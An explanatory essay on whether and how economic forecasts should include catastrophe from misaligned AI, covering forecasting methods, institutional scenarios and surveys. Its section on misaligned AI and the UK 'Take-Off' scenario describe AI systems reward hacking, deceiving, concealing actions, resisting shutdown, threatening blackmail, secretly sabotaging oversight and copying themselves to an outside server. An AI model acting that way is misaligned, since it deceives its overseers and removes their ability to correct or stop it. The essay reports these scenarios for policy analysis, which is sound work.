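# Catastrophic AI scenarios in economic forecasts: how to include them and why they are hard to model

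## Economic forecasts and catastrophic AI: the basic ideas

Economic forecasts estimate future output, employment, prices and interest rates, and governments, central banks and investors use them to plan. Forecasters usually assume that no catastrophe will occur, but many AI researchers think advanced AI could cause one as bad as human extinction. In June 2025, Wynne and Derr of the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas put both views on one chart in *Advances in AI will boost productivity, living standards over time*. They plotted US output per person from 1870 to 2024 and drew four paths from there to 2050.

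One path continues the historical trend of about 1.9% annual growth in output per person, which held through two world wars and the Great Depression. Another adds 0.3 percentage points to annual productivity growth for a decade. The remaining two show a technological singularity, a point at which AI surpasses human intelligence and the economy starts to change quickly and unpredictably. In the benign version, machines learn to produce everything, scarcity ends and output per person shoots up, while in the other, machines turn malevolent, humanity dies out and output falls to zero.

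Wynne and Derr preferred the modest boost, which they took from the bottom of a range by economists at Goldman Sachs. The range runs from 0.3 to 3.0 percentage points a year, with a median of 1.5. An extra 0.3 points for ten years would leave output per person about 3% higher than otherwise, compared with about 16% at Goldman's median. They wrote that both singularity lines were hypothetical and that they saw "little empirical evidence" for putting much weight on either. The article carries the usual notice that its views are the authors' and not the bank's.

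The chart spread anyway. Moneywise's *Viral Dallas Fed chart shows 3 possible AI futures* reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, shared it and that Jim Reid of Deutsche Bank wrote a client note about it. Reid thought it lacked a path in which AI disappoints and the investment bubble deflates. Thornhill's *Who's right about AI*, in the Financial Times, calls it rare for a central bank to model human extinction and uses the chart to contrast cautious economists with excited technologists. Thornhill and Moneywise both give growth on the boosted path as 2.1%, which is 0.2 points above trend rather than the 0.3 points given in the text of the Dallas Fed article.

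The harshest critic was Richey, a political scientist at Georgia State University. In *Even the Fed Has Caught the Singularity Bug*, he complained that no model, regression or spreadsheet stood behind the two extreme lines and called them "stories with axes". He is right about the missing model, though Wynne and Derr never claimed to have one. His objection also leaves open the harder question of how much weight the extreme lines should get. Giving them little weight still means giving them some, and the chart gives no probability for any of its four paths, so nobody can combine them into an expectation.

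Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Co-Founder Jack Clark Sees AI Driving US GDP Toward $44 Trillion* (2026) reports that Clark told an audience at the annual meetings of the International Monetary Fund and World Bank that he believed the singularity had begun. He cited an extreme scenario, modelled by Anthropic's economists, in which the US economy grows by roughly 9% a year to 2030. The upward line therefore has at least one model behind it, but the downward line is harder to model, first because of what a forecast measures.

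### GDP and how forecasters project it

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of the final goods and services that a country produces in a given period. The White House's *Analytical Perspectives Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) puts US GDP at $30.7 trillion for 2025 and projects $32.5 trillion for 2026. Part of any such rise comes from higher prices. Economists remove that part to get real GDP, then divide by population to get GDP per person, the usual rough measure of living standards.

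GDP counts production, not wealth, unpaid work or lives. A disaster that kills people therefore lowers GDP only as far as production falls, and it is unclear what GDP would mean after extinction. Large changes in one part of the economy can also be hard to see in total GDP. Import AI, a newsletter on AI research, describes a paper by economists from the University of Virginia, Anthropic and the Bank of Canada on an American "AI economy" that is growing at 2,000% a year but hardly shows in the national statistics.

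The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which supplies the US Congress with budget analysis, provides an example of how official forecasts are made. *CBO's Economic Forecast* (Betz, 2025) describes two models. A growth model projects potential output, the most that the economy can sustain. Its inputs are the labour force, the stock of capital such as buildings and machines, and total factor productivity, the efficiency with which firms turn labour and capital into output. A separate statistical model of the whole economy then projects actual output. For long-run productivity, CBO takes a weighted average of the past 25 years and adjusts it for whatever its staff expect to differ from those years. CBO already includes AI in its forecast. Its February 2026 outlook projects faster productivity growth as more firms adopt generative AI (CBO, 2026).

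Forecasters use judgement throughout. CBO's *An Introduction to the Congressional Budget Office* lists commercial forecasts, outside economists and a panel of advisers among the sources its staff use, and the staff decide how to interpret them. A forecast based on average productivity growth over 25 years cannot include a collapse that never happened in those years unless a forecaster adds it by judgement.

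The baseline is the path that the forecaster publishes as the central expectation. Leubsdorf (2025), in *Economic Forecasts and Projections*, quotes a dictionary that defines it as how the economy will develop if existing trends and policies continue unchanged. CBO's baseline has real GDP growing by 2.2% in 2026, and by an average of 1.8% a year from 2027 to 2036. An uncertainty band surrounds the baseline. CBO's *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026) gives roughly a two-thirds chance that growth in 2026 will fall between 0.5% and 3.9%. That leaves roughly a one-in-three chance that growth will fall outside the band, and the band doesn't show how far outside it could fall.

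The Bank of England draws its forecast band as a "fan chart", with shading that fades as outcomes become less likely. *The Inflation Report projections*, by Britton, Fisher and Whitley, explains how the Bank built the chart in the 1990s. Its rate-setting committee chose a central case, took the forecast errors of the previous ten years as a starting measure of uncertainty, adjusted that measure by judgement, and then decided whether the risks were greater on one side of the central case. The shading covered only 90% of the probability, so an outcome with a chance of a few per cent could fall entirely outside it.

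### Most likely, median and mean

A forecaster who has to summarize several possible outcomes in one number can publish the mode, the median or the mean. The mode is the most likely outcome. The median is the outcome with half of the probability on either side. The mean is the average of all the outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

In this invented example, an economy produces 100 today and has three possible levels of output ten years from now. The table below shows the three numbers for two cases. The probabilities are the same in both, and only the worst outcome differs, from weak growth in the first case to a total loss of output in the second.

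| | Probability | Worst outcome is weak growth | Worst outcome is disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst outcome | 5% | 110 | 0 |
| Ordinary growth | 60% | 120 | 120 |
| Strong growth | 35% | 130 | 130 |
| Mode | | 120 | 120 |
| Median | | 120 | 120 |
| Mean | | 123 | 117.5 |

The mode does not change because ordinary growth is still the most likely outcome. The median is the point at which the probabilities, added up from the worst outcome to the best, reach one half. It is 120 whether the worst outcome is 110 or zero, because it depends on how much probability lies below it and not on how bad the outcomes there are. The mean does depend on how bad they are, so changing the worst outcome from 110 to zero lowers it by 5% of 110, or 5.5, to below the outcome that the forecaster thinks most likely.

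With a smooth range of outcomes, the median does move, but very little. If CBO's band for 2026 has the shape of a normal bell curve, adding a one-in-a-thousand chance that output falls to zero within the year lowers mean growth by about a tenth of a percentage point and the median by less than a hundredth. Even if the chance is one in ten, the median falls by only about a quarter of a point, while mean growth falls to roughly minus 8%.

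Central banks regularly deal with milder versions of this gap. In August 2024, the Bank of England's most likely figures for inflation two and three years ahead were 1.7% and 1.5%, while its means were 2.0% and 1.8%, according to MNI's *Skew in the forecasts the most surprising part of today's communication* (2024). The means were higher because the committee saw more risk above its central case than below it. When the risks balance, the mode, median and mean coincide, as they did in the February 2015 growth forecast that the Bank of England (2015) later tabulated.

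Including a catastrophe in a forecast would take the same arithmetic that the Bank uses to get from the mode to the mean. Britton and colleagues give the example of 1997, when several British building societies became banks and their members received windfall payments. The Bank assumed that people would spend only a small part of the money in the first year, but thought that if this was wrong, they would probably spend more. To account for this lopsided risk, the staff ran a model on the alternative assumption, the committee gave that assumption a probability, and the weighted effect shifted the mean. The procedure does not rule out extinction as the alternative, but for AI the committee would lack two things it had in 1997, a model of the alternative and some experience to base the probability on.

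In its January 2026 forecast, CBO says it aims for "the middle of the range of likely outcomes", which is closer to a median than to a mean. An agency with this aim can leave out a small chance of disaster and still publish the right number by its own standard. But people make a mistake if they base a decision on that number as if it were an average over everything that might happen.

### Conditional forecasts and scenarios

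Forecasts also rest on conditions, some of which the forecaster does not expect to hold. CBO assumes that current laws will stay broadly as they are, although Congress changes them often. Its projections could be perfectly accurate given existing laws, CBO points out, and actual outcomes would almost certainly still differ from them. The Bank of England's early fan charts assumed unchanged interest rates. Each of these is a conditional forecast, a statement of what happens if something else is the case. An unconditional forecast averages over everything that the forecaster thinks might happen, with each possibility weighted by its probability:

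expected growth = P(C) × growth if C + P(not C) × growth if not C

Here C is any condition, such as rapid AI progress, and P(C) is its probability. If a forecaster expects growth of 5% with rapid progress and 2% without it, and gives rapid progress a 30% chance, the unconditional forecast is 2.9%. Each of the three figures is a legitimate answer to a different question, so people with the same beliefs can seem to disagree because they quote different figures. Most baselines also have an unstated condition, that no catastrophe occurs. Anyone who treats such a baseline as unconditional will overstate the mean by an amount that depends on the catastrophe's probability and size.

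A scenario is a described path of events whose consequences an analyst works out, with or without giving it a probability. CBO builds scenarios with a statistical model that predicts many economic variables from their past values. Its staff fix the future path of a few variables, use the model to project the rest, and compare the resulting budget with the baseline (CBO 2023). The Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) likewise presents alternatives to its central projection, partly so that the committee can compare how different interest-rate policies would perform in them. Such scenarios are useful even if nobody knows how likely they are, but an analyst needs a probability to include a scenario in a mean forecast.

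All four Dallas lines were scenarios in this sense, but some commentators treated them as something stronger. Thornhill described the boosted path as the researchers' central forecast, and Rogelberg (2026), in *AI's productivity gains are years away*, reported that Reid had pointed to "data" from the Dallas Fed showing three outcomes for AI, including extinction. Richey's criticism is strongest against that reading, because the purple line would be indefensible as a forecast of extinction. A picture of what some people fear needs no regression, though it also gives a forecaster very little to work with.

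### What misaligned AI means

The researchers who worry about extinction are mostly concerned with misaligned AI, not the malevolent machines that Wynne and Derr wrote of. An AI system is misaligned when it pursues objectives that diverge from what people want, which it can do without malice. Developers train a modern system instead of writing down its goals. The system produces outputs, a scoring process rewards some of them, and the tendencies that earn reward grow stronger. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the largest companies respond to AI risks, describes two ways this can go wrong. In reward hacking, the system finds a way to score well without doing what the scorers wanted. In goal misgeneralisation, it learns a goal that fitted the training situations and then applies it where it does not fit. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that a misaligned system might give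 false information, conceal what it has done or resist being shut down. Such behaviour is a nuisance in a weak system. The report mentions an early chatbot that threatened a user with blackmail, which nobody had intended, and says it is unclear whether such incidents foreshadow worse. In the catastrophic case, a system too capable for people to correct or stop pursues a goal incompatible with human survival.

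Several other AI dangers are often reported alongside this one but call for different forecasts. In misuse, a person sets out to do harm, for example through a cyberattack, and the AI system does as its user asks. Mass unemployment could result from AI that works exactly as its owners want, and a stock-market crash could result from AI that earns less than investors hoped. Writers often mix these dangers together. The Korea Times' *From AI boom to economic bust* (2026) moves within a few paragraphs from an existential threat to lost jobs and a bursting bubble, and the gloom in Axios' *The AI doom-and-gloom scenario captivating Wall Street* (2026) concerns jobs, wages and share prices. One such scenario, which Fortune (2026) described in April, ended with unemployment at 10.2% and a 38% fall in the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Firms, markets and governments survive downturns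 this severe, and past recessions provide data on what happens next. No such data exist for a misaligned system taking control. The categories do overlap in places. For example, IBM's list of misaligned actions, which *Unmitigated?* quotes, includes people using AI agents for purposes beyond their intended use, which most readers would call misuse.

### The order of the work

A forecaster who wants to account for misaligned AI must first decide whether to include the scenario in the forecast, then define the catastrophe precisely enough that people could agree on whether it had happened. The next step is to estimate its probability, perhaps from expert opinion or market prices. The forecaster must then estimate the economic loss, build the risk into a growth model, and combine the possible futures into a publishable result. Anyone with a decision to make must also put a value on the risk.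 Because the evidence on AI changes from month to month, the forecaster has to keep testing and revising the result. Early mistakes carry through to the final result. If the catastrophe is vaguely defined, for example, even a careful probability is of little use to someone who must multiply it by a loss.

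## Deciding whether the scenario belongs in the forecast

A forecaster can handle a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI in three ways. The first is to include it in the published distribution with a probability and a loss, which lowers the mean. The second is to present it as a separate scenario without a probability. The third is to leave it out and tell readers so, for example by writing "this forecast assumes no catastrophe". Most forecasters leave it out without telling readers, who then can't know whether the forecaster considered the risk and dismissed it or never thought about it.

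Where the scenario belongs depends on what readers will do with the forecast. A budget office uses its baseline largely to estimate the cost of legislation. Its staff project the government's finances with and without a bill, and the difference is the cost. A chance of catastrophe would change both projections in much the same way, so it would hardly affect the difference. If there were a 5% chance that the economy would cease to exist before a programme began, an expected cost of $100 billion would fall to $95 billion. For this purpose, it is enough to state that the forecast excludes catastrophe. That is not enough when the bill is about AI, because the bill might change the probability of catastrophe, and the risk would then differ between the two projections.

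Central banks already test their interest-rate policies against scenarios, so they can use a scenario without a probability as long as they could respond to it. They could respond if an AI system crippled the payment network, but not if humanity went extinct. Safety agencies also need scenarios, to learn how a failure would unfold and what warning signs would come first. They will also need a probability once they have to compete for funding with agencies that deal with floods or pandemics.

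Investors come closest to needing the whole distribution, because their returns depend on every outcome in which they can still collect them. The risk of extinction may be a reason to save less, but it gives them no reason to prefer one asset to another, because no one would be left to collect the returns. A disaster that people survive, such as an accident after which governments seize the AI companies, matters more than extinction for choosing a portfolio.

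### Where institutions put it now

Since 2025, the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the research organisation RAND, the Anthropic Institute and the UK government have all published detailed AI scenarios. Only the UK government's scenarios include a misaligned system that escapes human control, and none of the four gives a probability for such an event.

The IMF and a University of Virginia initiative on the economics of transformative AI held a workshop for economists and AI specialists on 10 and 11 December 2025. About 30 IMF staff and 15 outside experts spent the second day on two scenarios, which Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues (2026) describe in *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, an IMF note published in April. Both scenarios assume that AI matches human experts within five years. The organisers took this timeline from the heads of leading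 AI companies. They knew it was much faster than median economic forecasts, but they wanted to prepare for events outside the usual range.

The two IMF scenarios differ only in how quickly societies adopt AI. In "baseline diffusion", which is not the Fund's published baseline, regulation, public resistance and a lack of infrastructure slow adoption. In "runaway diffusion", AI does the cognitive work in finance, health care and education with minimal human supervision, robots build more robots, and governments use AI in fiscal and monetary decisions. Participants discussed lost jobs, shrinking tax revenue, loan defaults and migration. They did not have to consider what would happen if the AI systems pursued their own aims, although that would do the most damage in an economy that runs with minimal supervision. The note mentions existential risk once, in a passage about interest rates.

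The Anthropic Institute, which belongs to the AI company Anthropic, published its scenarios in September 2026. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, built a model in which AI takes over a growing share of cognitive tasks. Output rises, and the workers whom AI displaces have to look for other jobs, which takes time. The model gives these results for the start of 2030:

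| | Modest change | Substantial change | Extreme change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP above its path without AI | 1.6% | 8.3% | 32.4% |
| GDP growth over the past year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Workers' share of income | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

The extreme case appears to be the scenario that Jack Clark cited at the IMF and World Bank meetings. Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to any of the three scenarios. They say in their introduction that the model omits catastrophic risks, political economy, business cycles and possible disruption in financial markets, and that any of these could be important in any of the scenarios. They know about catastrophic risk, since one of them, Charles Jones, had earlier published work that weighs AI-driven growth against existential risk.

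They also surveyed 10,980 American adults about when AI would manage each of eight tasks, how widely people would use it, how much time it would save, whether it would replace workers or assist them, and how long displaced workers would take to find new jobs. When the researchers put the answers into the model, the median result was close to the substantial scenario, with GDP 8.6% above its path without AI. None of the questions let respondents say that AI would cause a disaster. Someone who expected very capable AI to wipe out humanity in 2029 could have answered them all honestly and still have been counted as predicting high growth.

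RAND's study, *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), is more explicit about excluding catastrophe. It compares a "Tool World", in which AI only assists people, with an "Agent World", in which AI systems replace workers and researchers and can copy themselves. In 1,000 simulations from 2025 to 2045, Agent World's economy grew faster than Tool World's by an average of 3.8 percentage points a year (median 2.6) and ended up about 3.6 times as large. Agent World assumes that developers have solved the problem of alignment, which Sytsma calls unproven, and the model includes neither misbehaving AI nor catastrophe. The growth figures therefore estimate the economic gain if alignment succeeds.

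The UK government chose to use a separate scenario. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) sets out five futures that officials can use to test their policies. In "Take-Off", the most extreme, AI systems outperform human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks from 2029. The leading system has picked up goals during training that lead it to resist human control, and nobody has noticed. It secretly sabotages work that might limit its autonomy. By the time a leaked memo suggests that it tried to copy itself to an outside server, the system controls critical infrastructure. The United States and China are in an arms race, and officials dismiss the concerns.

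Take-Off ranks among the best of the five scenarios if judged only by GDP up to 2030. Growth reaches the levels of the post-war boom, though unemployment rises above recession levels. The severe harm appears only in a short outlook to 2040, in which the AI system might resort to extreme measures to keep or gain power. At worst, this could threaten humanity's existence.

### Reasons to leave it out

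Economists have modelled a boom without precedent, even though a lack of data is the most obvious reason for leaving AI takeovers out of a forecast. Korinek and colleagues describe the extreme scenario they modelled as going well beyond any event in history, in both size and speed.

They have an answer to the charge of inconsistency. Their scenarios depend on quantities that statisticians could measure, such as the share of tasks that AI can do and the share of firms that use it, so the data of the next few years will show which scenario is nearest. Misalignment has no equivalent measure yet. Researchers can count how often a system deceives its testers, but they have no accepted way to turn that count into a probability of catastrophe. That is a good reason to be reluctant to publish a probability, but forecasters can describe a scenario without giving one, so it is a weak reason to leave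 misalignment out altogether.

The Government Office for Science makes a more principled case against probabilities. It distinguishes risk from deep uncertainty, in which even the range of possible outcomes is unknown, and argues that more data or calculation cannot resolve deep uncertainty. Estimating the likelihood of each scenario was outside the scope of its work, but the work still involved judgements about likelihood. When officials built the original scenarios in 2023, they combined the extremes of five uncertainties into 32 possible futures and removed the implausible or incoherent ones, which left 13. Removing a future as implausible means giving it a probability near zero. Experts then voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. Officials who use the scenarios have to make similar judgements. The Department of Health and Social Care picked three of the five, including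 Take-Off, to test its own plans, and any department that spends money preparing for one future has less to spend on another.

Another argument is that no economic policy can help after human extinction. The policies that the IMF's participants discussed show that economists consider a scenario useful when policymakers can respond to it. If wages shrink as a share of income, governments can tax capital more. If people lose their jobs, governments can stop tying benefits to employment. If AI companies borrow too much, regulators can make banks hold more capital.

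A forecast of extinction would be useless after the event, but it can inform decisions made beforehand. Governments can still decide how quickly to let AI into critical systems, and what evidence to require first. The prospect of catastrophe could also affect public finances even if the catastrophe never happened. Barhoumi and colleagues, writing for the IMF, report that if investors came to expect either very rapid growth or a greater existential risk, real interest rates could rise before AI had made anyone more productive. Governments with large debts would then pay more to borrow. A finance ministry that left extinction out of its forecast because it could do nothing about it might therefore still face borrowing costs it had not planned for. Barhoumi and colleagues add that current interest rates show little sign that investors expect extremely rapid growth soon.

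Credibility is a more practical worry, as the reaction to the Dallas Fed's chart showed. If a finance ministry published a 2% chance of human extinction, the press would probably focus on that figure and ignore the growth forecast. The ministry's staff would also struggle to defend the 2%, because they could not easily refute an opponent who preferred 0.01% or 20%.

The UK's approach suggests that much of this danger comes from how the scenario is presented. Its officials published a story about a deceptive AI system, labelled it a scenario, stated on the first page that it was not government policy, and kept it apart from any official growth forecast. The Dallas Fed, by contrast, plotted extinction on the same axes as its preferred path. But keeping the scenario separate also means the Treasury's forecasters can ignore Take-Off, even though the Treasury took part in the workshops behind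 it.

The last argument for exclusion is that baselines are for ordinary planning. A city planning how many schools it will need in 2035 gains nothing from an average that includes futures with no children. If those futures have a 5% probability, the average is 95% of the schools the city would otherwise need, but it will actually need either all of them or none. I think exclusion works best in cases like this, which make up most uses of forecasts. Decisions about AI are different because they also affect how likely the catastrophe is.

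### Reasons to put it in

One reason to include a catastrophic scenario is that a mean forecast is too high if it leaves out a possible collapse. Forecasters who publish a mode or a median can reply that the omission hardly changes their number, but that does little to help readers who treat the number as a mean, for example by multiplying a growth forecast by a sum of money to find an expected return.

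Forecasters who already include AI face the stronger objection that the same progress could cause both the boom and the catastrophe. In Take-Off, firms and governments hand work to AI because it is so productive, which raises growth but also gives a misaligned system access to the power grid, the banks and the army. If a forecaster raises the growth forecast because AI is improving faster than expected, but implicitly leaves the chance of disaster at zero, the forecast includes the benefit of faster progress and none of the danger. The error grows as the forecaster becomes more optimistic about what AI can do.

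Growth and danger need not be linked that tightly. In "Augmented Growth", another of the Government Office for Science's futures, AI can do most of what a remote worker does and the economy booms, but allied countries agree on safety standards and the systems are mostly secure. In "Open Frontier", AI progress slows but security is poor, scoring 2 out of 5. Experts chose the futures for their variety, so these examples don't show how often growth and danger would go together. But because the link differs between them, a forecaster has to make an assumption about it, and leaving the catastrophe out amounts to assuming there is no link.

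Sytsma defends separating growth from alignment as a clean way to study each question, and notes that the case for Tool World becomes stronger if AI agents can't be reliably aligned. But a growth estimate that leaves out alignment can mislead people who use it to make decisions. In the same simulations, getting AI agents that can copy themselves a year sooner is worth about 60% of a year's GDP, or about 5% for each month, which is $1.4 trillion for the United States. Sytsma warns that this estimate leaves out the possibility that haste undermines the safety that the good outcome depends on. Without that warning, each month of safety testing would look like a $1.4 trillion loss with no benefit.

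People complain that readers assume an omitted scenario has zero probability. Forecasters can state that they excluded it, but this helps only if the statement appears wherever the number does. The headline on Clark's remarks gave GDP of $44 trillion and had no room for a list of omitted forces. If forecasters instead include a number for the scenario, readers may mistake a rough guess of 3% for a measurement, especially if it appears in a table next to the unemployment rate.

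Sytsma's study also shows how to make an exclusion more useful, by calculating how large the missing item would have to be to change the conclusion. Suppose a planner must choose between the two worlds. For each world, the study finds the guaranteed output that the planner would value as highly as the uncertain range in the simulations. This amount is always higher for Agent World, by a margin that depends on risk aversion (γ), which measures how fast the benefit of extra consumption falls as people get richer. With γ at 0.5, Tool World would need benefits outside the model, such as greater safety, worth 2.8 times 2025 GDP to make up for its slower growth. With γ at 10, which describes a very cautious planner, benefits worth 1.2 times 2025 GDP would be enough.

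Sytsma considers this a low bar, given what preventing extinction might be worth. For a reader who values avoiding a catastrophe at 100 years of GDP, Tool World would be the better choice in simple expected-value terms if it lowered the probability of catastrophe by 1.2 to 2.8 percentage points. This range counts only growth up to 2045. If the difference in growth continued after that, the threshold would rise to between 2.4 and 7.7 times GDP. Readers can use a calculation like this to see which probabilities would matter, even if the forecaster doesn't state a probability of catastrophe.

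These arguments suggest that the right treatment depends on how the forecast will be used. The lack of data and the threat to credibility weigh against putting a probability of extinction into an official baseline. Neither is a reason to leave the subject out entirely, because the forecaster can state the exclusion in one sentence and describe what it leaves out in a separate scenario. If the forecast will inform a decision about AI itself, the forecaster should also either give a probability or calculate the probability at which the decision would change.

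### A survey that asked for everything

Including a catastrophe in a forecast is harder than deciding that it belongs there. The best evidence comes from a survey by Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), reported in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago working paper. From October 2025 to February 2026, they asked people for unconditional, or "all-things-considered", forecasts of the American economy, which in principle cover even extinction. Their final sample had 69 economists, 27 people from AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average, and only about 3% of the experts they contacted completed it. Only two of the economists came from the group reserved for famous economists.

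Respondents also made forecasts for three levels of AI capability in 2030. With slow progress, AI is a useful assistant that can handle half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. With moderate progress, it can do nearly all freelance programming jobs that take a person five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere that people can. With rapid progress, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks and does years of research in months or days. An ability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable as a person. The scenarios describe only what AI can do, so respondents had to judge how widely people would use it and what effects it would have.

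On average, economists gave slow progress a 38.6% chance, moderate progress 47.4% and rapid progress 14.0%. A quarter of them gave rapid progress 6.7% or less, and another quarter gave it at least 20%. Superforecasters put the chance of rapid progress at 12.6% and the public put it at 18.1%.

The median economist expected growth of 2.5% a year from 2025 to 2029, all things considered, and 3.3% if AI progress was rapid. For 2045 to 2049, the figures were 2.5% and 3.5%. The table below gives the median forecasts for this later period, with the median 10th and 90th percentiles in brackets. A respondent's 10th percentile is their bad case, since they thought growth had a one-in-ten chance of falling below it.

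| | Everything considered | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% (0.4% to 5.0%) | 3.5% (1.0% to 7.0%) |
| AI experts | 3.0% (1.2% to 5.3%) | 5.3% (2.3% to 9.3%) |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% (1.0% to 5.0%) | 4.0% (1.0% to 7.0%) |

An extra percentage point of growth compounds, so by 2050 the economy would be 25% larger on the economists' rapid path than on their all-things-considered one. Even so, growth on the rapid path is only about as fast as it was after the Second World War, and no group's median came near the 30% a year that some writers on AI consider possible. Karger and colleagues found that the disagreement came mostly from different views of what very capable AI would do to the economy, and less from how soon people expected such AI to arrive.

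Asking economists to consider everything produced a forecast of 2.5% for 2025 to 2029, which is higher than eight of the nine official and private forecasts that the researchers compared it with. Those eight range from 1.9% to 2.1%. In all three expert groups, the bad-case forecast (the 10th percentile) is also at least as high when the experts assume rapid AI progress as when they don't.

In their written explanations, some economists named existential risk among the things that could hold back growth if AI progressed rapidly, along with social unrest and large numbers of people leaving the workforce. The researchers don't report how many did so, but it would be wrong to conclude that these people had considered extinction and found it negligible. Respondents with low growth forecasts tended to mention the extreme risks of rapid progress less often than those with high forecasts, which fits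 the idea that people who expect more from AI also see more danger in it.

The published figures could easily miss these worries. The survey asked for the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of growth, so a respondent who gave extinction a 5% chance would have entered almost the same three numbers as one who gave it none. The researchers then took the median across respondents, so a few people with extinction as their bad case would barely have affected the result. For a second analysis, they fitted a bell curve to each person's growth forecasts. A bell curve that matches the economists' figures for 2045 to 2049 has a standard deviation of about 1.8 percentage points. On that curve, a complete loss of output is more than 50 standard deviations from the middle, so its probability is effectively zero.

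Forecasting growth rates hides still more of a catastrophe's effect. The long-run question covers growth between the beginning of 2045 and the beginning of 2050. If a disaster halved the economy in 2038 and survivors were rebuilding ten years later, the correct answer could be very high. Zero growth means that output stays the same, which is normal in a sluggish year, yet one economist wrote that loss of control might destroy most of human civilisation and so reduce GDP growth to 0.

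The researchers planned for questions that a catastrophe would make meaningless. They told respondents who expected human economic activity to cease to enter −100% for growth in total factor productivity and explain why. For most other questions, the entry was zero. Zero works for household income, where it is the worst possible value, but it is misleading for some other measures. Extinction would be recorded as an unemployment rate of 0%, which is better than any economy has ever achieved, and as the richest tenth owning none of the wealth. If enough respondents had followed the instructions, the average unemployment forecast would have fallen as more of them expected extinction. A careful reader would need the written explanations to notice this.

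These rules also apply only when a question stops making sense. If people survived but permanently lost control of an economy that AI systems still ran, statisticians could still calculate GDP, and it might be growing quickly. A respondent who expected this would have had no reason to enter −100% for anything, and their forecast would have looked like a prediction of prosperity.

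## Defining the catastrophe so that it can be forecast

Many probabilities of AI "doom" have been published, but few can be used in a forecast as they stand. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, some people who quote a p(doom) mean human extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), an overview of AI dangers, notes the same variation and adds that there is no standard method for estimating p(doom).

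Even careful surveys combine different outcomes in one question. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" (quoted in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 2026). Someone who answers 5% might mean a 5% chance of extinction, or a 0.1% chance of extinction and a 4.9% chance that people survive but are permanently disempowered. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) points out that scenarios with the same p(doom) can differ in growth and welfare, so an economist needs to know which the respondent meant.

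That question also had no deadline. AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that a quarter of the respondents got a version limited to the next hundred years. The chance that something ever happens must be at least as high as the chance that it happens within a century, but neither can be calculated from the other alone. Even with a deadline, a forecaster needs an assumption about timing to convert the probability to a different date. Suppose someone gives catastrophe a 10% chance between the start of 2027 and the end of 2100. If the hazard rate (the probability per year, given that it has not happened yet) is constant, the chance by the end of 2050 is 3.4%. If all the danger comes in the first twenty years, it is 10%.

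### Five outcomes that do not overlap

Researchers call the worst outcomes existential catastrophes. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) follows the philosopher Toby Ord in including both human extinction and an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential to thrive. Nobody can measure that potential, so *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) uses numerical thresholds instead. Apart from extinction, it counts only a collapse in which, for at least a million years, world GDP stays below $1 trillion (roughly 1% of today's level) or the population stays below 1 million.

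These numbers are precise, but nobody alive today could check the last one. They also leave out a future in which AI systems run a rich economy and keep several million people alive but powerless. In a separate question about growth, the same researchers excluded output from AI that humans do not control. If they had applied that rule here, a complete AI takeover would have counted as a collapse in GDP, however much the AI systems produced.

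Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, treat extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment as separate outcomes that can overlap. A forecaster therefore can't add their probabilities to get the chance that at least one occurs. For example, if loss of control has a 5% chance, extinction has a 3% chance, and extinction would happen only after a loss of control, the chance of at least one is 5%, not 8%.

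The table below divides the future into five non-overlapping outcomes, based on what happens by the end of 2050. It covers only events that AI causes. The thresholds for a major harm event and a global catastrophe come from *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a Forecasting Research Institute survey from May and June 2026. The extinction threshold of 5,000 survivors comes from *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024). Each future belongs in the lowest row whose threshold it meets, so a disaster that kills everyone counts only as extinction.

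| Outcome | Threshold | Date | Can people recover? | Who could verify it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No catastrophe | No event reaches any threshold below | Whole period to the end of 2050 | Nothing to recover from | Statistical agencies and insurers |
| Major harm event | At least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | Event happens by the end of 2050 | Yes | Accident investigators and insurers |
| Global catastrophe | More than 10% of people die within five years | The five years end by the end of 2050 | Yes | Surviving census offices |
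| Permanent disempowerment | People are alive but cannot take back control of government and the economy | Control is gone by the end of 2050 | No | A panel could judge who holds power, but could only predict whether the loss is permanent |
| Extinction | Fewer than 5,000 people alive | Population falls this low by the end of 2050 | No | Nobody, in practice |

Major harm events range from 50 deaths to more than 800 million, so a forecaster could split the category at 1 million deaths. *Prioritizing risks from AI*, a study of the judgements of 272 experts, defines a catastrophic outcome as more than 1 million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. US policy values small cuts in the risk of death at about $10 million for each death avoided. At that rate, $100 billion corresponds to 10,000 deaths, which is far from both 50 and 1 million.

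"Damage" needs a definition too. Partway through their study, Rosenberg and colleagues had to tell their forecasters that it meant economic damage of the kind a natural disaster causes, and that it excluded falls in a company's market value, which could otherwise have counted as an AI disaster.

The five-year window for a global catastrophe excludes slow disasters. The Black Death and the Mongol conquests each killed about 20% of the world's people, but over decades, so Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* doubts that anything in recorded history would qualify. An AI disaster that unfolded as slowly would be listed in the table as a major harm event. Forecasters worried about slow disasters should use a longer window.

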